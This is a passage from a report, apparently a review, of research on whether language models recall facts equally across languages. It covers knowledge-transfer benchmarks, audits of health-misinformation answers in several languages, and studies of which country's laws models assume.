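The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of languages. TruthfulQA counts uninformative answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful. Models without post-training averaged higher truthfulness in Galician (54.1%) than in English (46.3%), partly because they gave such answers more often in Galician.

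### Questions about one country

To test whether models know a country best in that country's own language, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote roughly 800 questions on cities, artists, athletes, landmarks, festivals and politicians from 13 countries, and translated each question into the main language associated with each country. The answer is always the name of a country. Several models correctly answered in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia but got it wrong in English. The 14 models tested were open models, mostly from 2024, so the error rates are out of date for the best current systems.

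The researchers calculate three scores from two error rates, both fractions between 0 and 1. The error rate is *a* when the language matches the country, as with a question in Arabic about a Saudi artist, and *n* when it doesn't.

- Factual recall = 3/2 × (1/(*a* + *n* + 1) − 1/3)
- Transferability = 2 × (1/(|*a* − *n*| + 1) − 1/2)
- Combined score = 2 × recall × transferability / (recall + transferability)

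The constants make each score range from 0 to 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either of them is low.

Llama 3 70B, the best model in the test, got 2.36% of questions wrong when language and country matched and 9.85% wrong when they didn't. Its recall score uses the sum of the two rates, 0.1221, and is 3/2 × (1/1.1221 − 1/3), or about 0.84. Its transferability score uses their difference, 0.0749, and is 2 × (1/1.0749 − 1/2), or about 0.86. The combined score is about 0.85.

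The model made about four times as many errors when the language didn't match the country, even though its transferability score was 0.86. The score depends on the difference in percentage points between the two error rates, which is small whenever both rates are small.

A model with equal error rates always scores 1 for transferability, so one that was wrong half the time in every language would score 0.25 for recall and 0.40 overall. Phi-3 14B, a small Microsoft model, has almost the same overall score, 0.41, with error rates of 25% and 56%. It is much more accurate than the hypothetical model when people ask about their own country in its language. The overall score doesn't show this difference, so the two error rates are more informative than any of the three scores.

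The larger model helped mainly when language and country didn't match. Llama 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as the 70B version, was wrong 4.6% of the time when they matched, about two points more than the 70B version. When they didn't match, it was wrong 25.8% of the time, 16 points more than the 70B version.

Some of the home-language advantage may come from guessing. In a matching question, the right answer is always the country associated with the language, so a model that always named that country would get every matching question right and all the others wrong. The design can't separate this habit from knowledge of the country, so the error rates may overstate the loss between languages.

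### Facts found in one language's sources

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem because its answers can be any name, date or place. The researchers looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia and had been viewed at least 100 times in 2023. Gemini wrote a question from each article, and human reviewers removed questions about general knowledge. The reviewers also added context that a foreign reader would need, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about the television programme *Survivor*. This left 384 questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The researchers translated each question into the other 11 languages, with human checks.

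The source language is the language of the original article, which is German for the Brad Pitt question. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language under test. The transfer score counts only questions the model got right in the source language, and is the share of those it also got right in the language under test. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language, which the last column of the table shows. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *ECLeKTic*, a Google Research blog post about the test.

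| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Accuracy in source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on 2.0 Pro mostly by transferring more facts across languages. Its accuracy in the source language rose by about four points, while its transfer score rose by 12.

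In the newest published results, Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash transferred best of their 20 models. It answered 60.5% of the *ECLeKTic* questions correctly outside the source language, 8.0 points lower than in the source language. On the translated exam, the same model scored 1.4 points higher in other languages than in English. There was a clear break between older and newer models on the exam and the maths problems, but not on *ECLeKTic*.

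Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall success was 34.5% with no hint and 35.3% when the prompt suggested drawing on knowledge from other languages. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the article raised it to 47.4%. Evidently, the model had stored some facts that it couldn't retrieve from the translated question alone. With the article itself in the prompt, overall success was 94.3%. This shows that the model could understand the questions and write the answers, but it doesn't measure the model's stored knowledge, because the article contains the answer.

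Bajpai and colleagues argue that recall without a search tool matters less in practice now that models can look things up. The 94.3% figure supports this argument, provided the search finds the right page. To answer a question in Korean about a fact documented only in Hebrew, the model would have to search in a language the user never mentioned.

Missing Wikipedia articles are also only a rough sign of what a model's training text lacked. A fact with no Italian article may still appear on other Italian websites, and a model that learned it there would wrongly seem to have carried it over from another language. Experiments that remove chosen facts from the training data control for this better.

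Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, avoided the problem by teaching models facts that were too recent for them to know. They collected films, songs and sports matches from January to August 2025, at least six months after the models' training data ended, and discarded any item that a model could already state correct facts about. They trained six small open models on documents about the remaining items in one language, and gave them multiple-choice questions in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. A typical question asks for the final score of a baseball game.

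When a model answered a question correctly in the language of the documents, it also answered correctly in another language 57% (OLMo 2 7B) to 75% (Qwen2.5 7B) of the time. Models can therefore recall a fact in a language they have never seen it in, which rules out the strictest version of the exposure account, where a model learns each fact separately in each language. The true rate of transfer is lower than these figures, because a model guessing among the four options would be right about 25% of the time. The training was also brief and concentrated on a few documents, and pretraining on trillions of words may work differently.

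Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than among the three European languages. It also depended on direction, with facts often transferring less well from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Qwen, which probably learned from more Chinese text than the other models, transferred facts into Mandarin relatively well.

Hupkes and Bogoychev also had people translate each language's local questions into English. Although models are usually strongest in English, they did worse on the translated questions for most languages. On average across languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher in the local language than in English, Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher, and GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher. Hindi was an exception, with models doing better on the English translations.

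Scores were low in every language. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the 11 models, averaged 34.4% on the local questions, with a 35-point gap between its best and worst languages. Scores were low partly because an answer had to match one on a list word for word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English answers so often broke the required format that the researchers left it out of the comparison with English.

Of the questions that the best models answered correctly in either the local language or English, they answered only 46% correctly in both. This figure understates the overlap. If a model got 30 questions right in each language, 46% would mean that about 19 of the 30 were the same questions. The model would still get around a third of the questions it answered correctly in one language wrong in the other.

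### Alphabets and reasoning

On *ECLeKTic*, how well facts transfer between two languages seems to depend more on whether they share a script than on how closely they are related. German and Indonesian belong to different families but both use the Latin alphabet, and Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly answered in Indonesian every German question it had answered correctly in the original. Of the Portuguese questions it had answered correctly, it answered only 23.5% correctly in Japanese.

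Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held fixed, and included each model's score on a reading test in the question's language to account for differences in language ability. Asking in a language that shares the source language's script raised the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points on *ECLeKTic* and 13 on *MultiLoKo*. With script held fixed, a shared language family made no detectable difference, and asking in the source language gave no detectable advantage over asking in another language with the same script.

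Bajpai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger group of models. On *ECLeKTic*, the average transfer slope was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. On the translated exam and the maths problems, script made almost no difference. An obvious explanation is that *ECLeKTic* questions, unlike most exam and maths questions, depend on recognising names, and a rare name can look completely different in another script.

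Two experiments support this explanation. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, kept the original spelling of names in translated questions. This recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost outside the source language. Bandarkar and colleagues instead inserted the original name at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. For Qwen3 235B, this closed more than a third of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of question.

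Models can sometimes answer correctly even when the spelling of a name is unfamiliar. In an example from Piratla and colleagues, Gemini correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

These results only partly fit the wording account. Errors do cluster around names that change between languages, but much of the difficulty was in recognising names in the question rather than in writing the answer.

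Extra reasoning helps models transfer knowledge between languages, but it doesn't close the gap. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models transferred knowledge better with a reasoning step than without one on all three tests, including *ECLeKTic*. The models usually reasoned for 15% to 20% longer when a question wasn't in the source language, so people who ask in other languages may pay more and wait longer. Bandarkar and colleagues tested five models that almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, and the difference between scripts remained.

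Bandarkar and colleagues then trained two models to consider how translation might have altered a name. A few hundred examples were enough to change how the models began their reasoning, but Qwen3 30B's accuracy on *ECLeKTic* rose only from 18.1% to 18.9%. Questions that crossed scripts benefited more. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning might achieve more, but they didn't try it.

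### Noise and mistranslation

Some of the apparent loss between languages could be chance. A model often gives different answers to the same question, and this alone lowers the *ECLeKTic* transfer score. Suppose a model has the same chance of answering each question correctly in two languages, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It will get half the questions right in each language. Its chance of getting a question right in both languages is the square of its chance in one, and these squares average 1/3 over all the questions. Although this model is equally good in both languages, its transfer score is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or about 67%, the same as GPT-4o's.

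This kind of chance variation can make a model look worse at transfer than it is, but it leaves the average accuracy in the two languages equal. It can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash scored eight points lower outside the source language, or why results are worse when the script changes.

Piratla and colleagues make a stronger version of the objection, arguing that models usually have the same information in both languages but answer less consistently outside the source language. One of their examples is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation founded in 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the right year in Hindi. In other languages its answers varied widely but centred on about the right year. If the model had no access to the fact, its guesses would be unlikely to centre there.

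To test this more widely, the researchers collected ten answers per question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They converted the *ECLeKTic* answers into numerical representations of their meaning and compared the source-language average with the average for the other languages. For about 90% of questions, the difference was no larger than they would expect between correct answers in different languages. They conclude that inconsistency causes most of the gap.

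The 90% figure probably overstates how consistent the model's answers are across languages. It is a share of all questions, including those the model got right in every language and those it got wrong in the same way in every language. The researchers also averaged the answers from all 11 other languages, so good answers in French and Spanish could hide a complete failure in Hebrew.

In another test, the prompt also included five translations of the question, none of them in the script of the source language. The transfer measure rose from 50.9 to 54.8 for GPT-5 and from 23.7 to 35.7 for DeepSeek-R1. The translations may have made the answers steadier, but the improvement could also come from the several spellings of each name that they provide.

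The gap still affects users even if inconsistency explains most of it. Someone who asks once in Hebrew when Kreeda Bharti began gets one of the scattered answers, not their average. The finding matters mainly for choosing a fix, because asking the model several times and using the most common answer requires far less computation than retraining it. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages well represented in the training data. It may not apply to a language such as Twi, in which a model may not understand the question at all.

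Bad translation is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with Google Translate, every model's average score fell, by between 2% and 34% of its original value. A study using such translations could easily report a gap between languages that the software had created. The original versions of the maths problems also contained errors, and Bajpai and colleagues used a corrected set. But Calvo Figueras and colleagues found no significant difference in average truthfulness between professional translations and ones by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 100 of the 817 verdicts changed in each comparison, but the changes largely cancelled out.

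The best evidence against mistranslation as the main cause is the hint experiment on *ECLeKTic*. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94.3% of the same translated questions correctly in both languages once it had the article, so few of them can have been unintelligible. A strangely spelled name could still have caused errors without the article, which would make clear who or what the question was about. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, which could make some of the translated questions ambiguous. People who ask about a foreign person or place in their own language also have to choose a spelling, so removing every such question would make the test less like real use.

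## Audits of health claims and fact-checked rumours across languages

Translated exams contain few local facts, but professional fact-checkers routinely check local rumours. Their published verdicts cover many thousands of claims in the languages in which people spread them, and researchers can compare these verdicts with a model's answers.

### What fact-checkers have collected

*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) is a dataset of short statements in 25 languages, each with a verdict from expert fact-checkers. It has 31,189 claims from 85 websites, according to *SEEK* (2026), and sorts the verdicts into seven classes, including "mostly true" and "hard to categorize". It excludes websites that publish their checks in English, to avoid overlap with older datasets (*When Scale Meets Diversity*, 2025), so its claims are ones that fact-checkers working in other languages chose to check.

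Later collections are larger or serve other purposes. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiClaim, which pairs 28,000 social media posts in 27 languages with 206,000 professional fact-checks in 39 languages, to test whether software can find an existing fact-check that answers a new post. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) collects 6,980 claims about images from 22 fact-checking organisations. Each claim is in one or two of ten languages. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had checked in 51 languages. About 17% of these claims, roughly 37,000, concern health.

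English still dominates fact-checking. *Lost in Translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that of the 181 organisations the International Fact-Checking Network had verified, 86 used English, 11 used Spanish and 10 used French. A rumour in a language without fact-checkers won't appear in any of these collections, even if many people believe it.

Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses EuroVerdict, a set of 1,642 claims in eight European languages, most of them labelled "refuted". A model that called every claim false would score well on such a set. This complicates comparisons between languages, because a model that called claims false more often in Greek than in German would score higher in Greek without being better at telling true claims from false ones.

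### How often a rumour crosses languages

Around 33% of repeated misinformation claims appear in more than one language, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from a 2023 preprint by Quelle and colleagues, who collected 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages. They converted each claim into a numerical representation of its meaning and linked any two claims whose similarity was above 0.875, where 1 means identical. Of the claims that fact-checkers had examined more than once, 33.79% appeared in more than one language. In the journal version, *Lost in translation* (2025), which uses 264,487 fact-checks, the figure is 32.26%.

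The one-third figure covers only repeated claims. In the journal version, just 10.26% of fact-checks concerned a claim that somebody had also checked elsewhere. A third of that is about 3%, so roughly 97% of all fact-checks had no match in another language.

These percentages depend on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. In the preprint, about 7% of fact-checks had a match at a similarity threshold of 0.9, and 32% did at 0.8. The chosen threshold seems to produce few false matches, since human coders rejected only 7 of the 100 least similar pairs they sampled, but it could miss true ones. *MultiClaimNet* (2025) groups matching claims in a different collection, and about half the groups in its largest dataset contain more than one language. Uneven fact-checking coverage also means that some spread between languages goes unrecorded, such as when a rumour moves from French into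 Wolof but nobody checks it in Wolof.

In the preprint, 80.7% of the claims found in several languages stayed within one language family. Claims mentioning Pfizer were especially likely to cross languages, while claims containing "law" or "government" were more likely to stay in one language.

A rumour that stays in one language is hard for a model to assess because the model may have had little relevant text to learn from. Hundreds of posts might repeat the rumour while a single article corrects it, and English text can't fill the gap if nobody has corrected the rumour in English. A search tool doesn't help either when there is no correction to find. The model then has to rely on general knowledge, which may be enough to reject a miracle cure but not a claim about what one clinic puts in its injections.

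In a similar experiment, Guo, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the believability of claims about events after its training data ended, on a scale from 1 to 7. The model rated true claims 1.27 points above false ones when it reported general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 points above when it reported no factual basis. The size of this drop may not carry over to local rumours, because an AI model wrote the false claims and they concerned recent news.

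The researchers then described to the model the persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, and reminded it that persuasive writing isn't proof of falsehood. The difference on the unfamiliar claims rose from 0.28 to 1.66 points, so a model can judge a claim partly by how it is written. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, it became more suspicious of true claims and separated true from false less well than with no briefing.

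### Authorised health claims in 21 languages

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, carried out one of the broadest audits of health claims across languages. They took 1,975 claims from the official British and EU registers of what companies may say about the health effects of food. GPT-4o-mini translated the claims, giving versions in 21 languages. Seven models then judged whether the available evidence supported each claim. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Phi-4, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 8B, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

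Average accuracy was about 98% in Portuguese, 97% in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish also scored towards the lower end. Accuracy tended to fall as grammar differed more from that of English, most steeply for Mistral and Phi-4. Chinese scored low despite having a vast amount of digital text, so the amount of text alone can't explain the ranking.

However, every claim in this test was true, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100% in all 21 languages. The lower score in Persian could mean that the models are worse at telling true nutrition claims from false ones in Persian, or that they are more likely to reject any claim in Persian. That second tendency would raise their Persian scores on a typical fact-checking dataset, where most claims are false. A test would need both true and false claims in each language to distinguish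 these explanations.

Mistranslation probably accounts for only part of the gap. Garg and Fetzer converted the translations back into English and measured their similarity in meaning to the originals. The average similarity was 0.91, with no language below 0.87, and using Gemini as the translator gave almost the same result. However, no person rated the translations, and a similarity score can stay high even when one important word is wrong.

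A bigger limitation is that the claims are European, and translating them into Hindi doesn't add any Indian ones. The translated exams have the same problem. Garg and Fetzer acknowledge that their audit doesn't cover remedies specific to one culture.

They also gave the models 9,088 health claims that journalists had labelled true or false, apparently only in English. Accuracy was much lower, from about 56% for Phi-4 to 72% for the best models. The original release of this collection had 6,176 true claims and 3,570 false ones, so always answering "true" would have been right about 63% of the time and probably more accurate than Phi-4.

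The models were most accurate on claims about COVID-19 and least accurate on those about general health. By source, they did best on statements from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and worst on abstracts from *Nature*'s website. Garg and Fetzer consider these gaps at least as large as those between languages. They suggest that short statements with a named source are easier to judge than an abstract that combines several cautious findings, and that developers trained models specifically to handle COVID-19 myths. Both explanations are plausible, but the audit didn't test them. A claim's measured reading difficulty made little difference to accuracy.

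### Questions that assume a cancer myth

People more often ask a chatbot a question that assumes a myth is true than ask it to label a statement as true or false. In *Safer in Translation?*, Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such questions using Cancer-Myth, a set of 585 physician-reviewed English questions that each contain a false assumption about cancer, such as that a side effect is inevitable. They had 500 of the questions translated into five Indian languages and gave them to three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often each model identified the false assumption and fully addressed it.

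| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 47.5% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Marathi | 22.0% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Malayalam | 15.2% | 56.3% | 85.6% |
| Telugu | 14.4% | 51.0% | 82.1% |
| Tamil | 10.0% | 45.7% | 85.3% |
| English (original results) | 1.5% | 15.4% | 5.8% |

On these figures, all three models corrected the assumption far more often in the Indian languages than in English. But Palnitkar and colleagues copied the English results from the original Cancer-Myth study, which used all 585 questions, and they warn that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

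The choice of questions can't explain the gap. GPT-4o's 5.8% in English is about 34 of the 585 questions. Even if all 34 were among the 500 that Palnitkar and colleagues chose, its English score on those 500 would be only 6.8%.

A more likely explanation is how the English questions were created. Cancer-Myth is an adversarial test in which one model wrote the questions, another answered them and a third judged the answers. If questions were kept because a model failed on them in English, then any rewording, even in English, would make them easier. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo in English but better in every Indian language, which would make sense if the questions had been selected because GPT-4o or a similar model got them wrong. Running the same 500 questions in English, with the same judge and model versions, would largely settle whether language matters.

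Palnitkar and colleagues prefer a linguistic explanation. They argue that Malayalam and Tamil have concise ways to deny something, and that particles in Hindi and Marathi questions make it easier for a strong model to reject the premise. They didn't test this, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst in Tamil, which by their argument should have helped.

To guard against translation errors, the researchers had a native speaker translate the questions into each language. Translators followed a guide that forbade stating the myth outright or adding a negation, since either would make the false assumption easier to spot. Bilingual reviewers checked a sample and had faulty items revised. But each language had only one translator, who could have raised that language's scores by consistently making the assumption more obvious. GPT-4o judged all the answers using English instructions, and the researchers didn't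 adjust it for each language.

Comparisons among the Indian languages are more reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected nearly five times as many assumptions in Hindi as in Tamil, whereas GPT-4o did about equally well in both. The paper's second score counts a full correction as 1, a partial one as 0 and a missed assumption as −1. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the assumption in about 79% of the Tamil questions and GPT-4o in about 4%.

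Palnitkar and colleagues also report that models more often correct myths that public health campaigns in Indian languages cover well, such as herbal miracle cures. The exposure account predicts this, although they give no figures by topic. The questions still come from English-language myths.

### Myths native to a region

Some studies that seem to concern a region's own myths also use translated material. For *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) translated an English collection of misinformation from mental health videos into Bangla, and Bangla-speaking health experts reviewed the resulting dataset. The researchers had found no established Bangla collection. The dataset can help test how well small models process Bangla, but it isn't a sample of what people in Bangladesh believe.

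*Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini 17 questions about pregnancy, including some about myths common in India. It concluded that ChatGPT and Perplexity in particular could help counter such myths. The study measured the answers' readability with formulas designed for English, so it tests local beliefs but not the languages in which many Indian women would ask about them.

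Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a country's own rumours in *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*. They asked four models to judge 2,708 health claims from Tencent Fact Check, a Chinese website that refutes rumours. GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie Bot were each right 87.3% of the time, iFLYTEK Spark 87.0% and GPT-3.5 81.8%. About 75% of the claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored about 75%. The prompt also included a worked example whose answer was "false", which may have made the models more likely to reject claims.

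The two Chinese models had no advantage over GPT-4. This is slightly surprising on the exposure account, because they probably learned from a larger share of Chinese text. But many of the claims are not specific to China. For example, medical text in many languages contradicts the claim that children cannot develop diabetes. The models made most of their mistakes on food and on nutrition for mothers and infants. All four accepted the claim that water left over from washing rice can be used for beauty, which the fact-checkers rated false, and they explained their wrong answers fluently.

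### Audits of deployed chatbots

Chatbot products can differ from the models researchers test, because the products may search the web and follow extra instructions. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini in English and Arabic on how people with diabetes should manage their medicines while fasting. The researchers compared 276 answers with international guidelines for diabetes during Ramadan. The table shows the share of the 46 answers from each chatbot in each language that were harmful or contradicted the guidelines.

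| Chatbot | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.2% | 10.9% |
| Copilot | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Gemini | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| All three | 8.0% | 13.8% |

The share of answers that fully followed the guidelines was almost the same in English (76.8%) and Arabic (77.5%). Harmful answers were more common in Arabic overall, but the effect of language on safety was not statistically significant, and ChatGPT did better in Arabic. The study had too few answers to rule out either a substantial extra risk for Arabic speakers or no extra risk. Comparing only the share of correct answers would miss this possible risk, which depends on how harmful the other answers are.

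Journalists have audited chatbots on a wider range of rumours. NewsGuard, a company whose staff track false claims in the news, found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false information 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, as Farid and colleagues report. The rates were 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection. These figures aren't divided by language, so they can't show whether a Spanish speaker is more likely to be given false information than an English speaker. Because the rates differ so much between chatbots, a comparison of languages needs to use the same chatbots in each language.

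### A vaccine rumour from Ghana

*Fake news, misinformation, vaccine hesitancy and the role of community engagement* records rumours that people in southern Ghana had heard about COVID-19 vaccines, including that the vaccines would make African men impotent and African women infertile, and that Ghana was receiving different vaccines from those in Europe. Rumours about infertility and secret experiments have also spread about the malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, according to *From social media engagement to public health action*.

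Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in Twi, a major language of Ghana, how long she should wait to have a baby after getting "the vaccine they made for Africans". To answer well, the chatbot must detect the rumour in her question, tend to correct such rumours and have accurate information.

To recognise the rumour, the model has to understand the Twi and identify her two unstated assumptions. A model with weak Twi may miss these and treat the question as a routine one about the timing of a vaccination, even if it would reject the bare statement "the vaccine makes women infertile".

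The model also has to be willing to contradict her instead of politely suggesting a number of months. Doubting every claim would not work as well, because rumours sometimes have a real basis. For instance, Tencent's fact-checkers rejected a claim that COVID-19 vaccines enlarge women's breasts, but explained that the vaccine can make lymph nodes in the armpit swell for a few weeks. A model that dismissed everything a worried user reported would wrongly deny the swelling too.

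The evidence on vaccines and fertility is the same in Accra and London, and there is plenty of English text about it, so the model may be able to use it when answering in Twi. To answer the claim about a separate African vaccine, it also needs information on which vaccines Ghana received and who approved them. Ghana's official language is English, so official statements are probably in English, even if the rumour reached her in Twi. If the model doesn't have those details, it can still correct the part about fertility, say that it can't identify the vaccine she received and suggest that she ask the clinic.

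A few extra questions would help identify which step failed. If the model correctly answers "Does this vaccine cause infertility?" in Twi but accepts the assumption in her original question, it has the knowledge but fails to recognise or challenge the assumption. If it answers correctly only in English, it isn't applying that knowledge in Twi. If it can't name the vaccines Ghana used in either language, it probably never learned them, and making it correct people more often would not supply the answer.

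## Audits of answers about local laws and public institutions

A chatbot can answer a question about local law using the rules of the wrong jurisdiction (country or region), as when it describes China's unemployment insurance to a Chinese speaker in Germany. It can also choose the right jurisdiction but get the details of Germany's scheme wrong because it lacks information about the law. The user can correct the first error by adding "in Germany" to the question, but this won't supply the missing information.

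### Which country's rules a model assumes

Wang and Suresh measured only the assumption. Their 60 short prompts cover taxes, employment, health care, education, civil rights and data protection, without naming any country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese. They tested four models from American developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

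Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: no added instruction, a request for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and a demand for a single answer. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written which answer, labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose rules it mainly used. A second person labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first annotator on 83%. The table combines the results from all seven models.

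| Instruction | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several places compared | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Be helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Give one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
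| Give one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Under every instruction, all seven models used US rules more often in English, and Chinese rules more often in Chinese. The developer's home country mattered much less than the language. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used US rules 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American models, which were more likely to use a third country's rules.

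The 74.5% figure depends on an instruction that few people would give a chatbot. Without that instruction, fewer than a quarter of the English answers used US rules alone, and nearly half compared several countries. The Chinese default hardly depended on the instruction, so it is more likely to affect ordinary users. Some extra caution is justified in English, because it is an official language in dozens of countries and so reveals less about where a user lives than Chinese does.

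Some of the prompts also contain hints about place. The English ones use American spelling and vocabulary, such as "labor unions" rather than the British "trade unions". The Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one includes the name of an appeal procedure in mainland law. Real questions contain similar hints, and it isn't unreasonable for a model to use them, but they make it harder to attribute the whole effect to language.

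Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated a cause. English text about income tax may be mostly about American tax, and Chinese text mostly about Chinese tax. The people who rated answers during post-training may have preferred American examples, or a provider may have added hidden instructions about the user's region. The study covers only two languages, and its prompts are bare phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". Someone seeking help would usually say more and might mention a city or a currency. Wang and Suresh also didn't check whether the rules in the answers were accurate.

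The English default is weaker on real questions. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put English questions from public collections of chatbot conversations to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An automatic judge found that 9.1% of answers without web search, and 13.1% with it, assumed American laws, institutions or norms although nothing in the question pointed to a country. The rates are low partly because many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. A model with web search still has to decide which country to search for, and search significantly reduced the default only in Gemini.

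### When an English default transfers too well

Models learn a great deal about American institutions from English text, and they can misapply it when people in other countries write in English. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report from the magazine *CanadianSME* about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Canada and the United States both have federal tax brackets, deductions and an April filing deadline, so a Canadian reader might not notice that an answer describes the American system, especially if the model can describe that system in detail.

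This is transfer between countries that share a language. The audit shows little sign of American rules carrying over into another language, since they appeared in only 1.0% of Chinese answers without an instruction and 2.4% when the model had to give one answer. This is some evidence against the local-answer account of errors in Chinese, which attributes them to knowledge carried across languages. The models seem instead to have relied on Chinese text about China.

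Chinese may be unusual in this respect, because so much has been written in it about the institutions of one country. A model answering in Twi or Tajik would have far less local legal text to draw on and might apply American or Russian rules instead. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, found signs that default answers to vague questions best suit people in rich Western countries. Neither they nor Wang and Suresh show how models answer legal questions in a low-resource language.

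### Whether a model knows the right country's law

To test legal knowledge separately, a researcher has to name the law or the place so that the model doesn't have to assume it. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked 60 questions about each of two personal data laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Every question was asked in both Arabic and English. Some asked which article covers a subject, such as sending data abroad. Others suggested a wrong article to see whether the model would agree, or asked for an article that doesn't exist. The model could always reply that there was no such article or that it was unsure.

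On the direct questions, the three models named the right article of the GDPR 94% to 100% of the time. For the Saudi law, they were right 6.5% to 40% of the time, and 60% to 77% of their answers were fabricated citations. Alrajeh also counts a citation as fabricated if it names a real article that covers something else. The Saudi law has 43 articles and the GDPR has 99, so a model that guessed would have done better on the Saudi law.

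Comparing the four combinations of two laws and two languages can help show whether the language of the question or where the law applies matters more. Alrajeh reports accuracy for each law and for each language, but not for each combination. The figures in the table combine all question types.

| Model | GDPR | Saudi law | Asked in English | Asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 89% | 29% | 63% | 58% |
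| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 32% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 46% | 76% | 65% |

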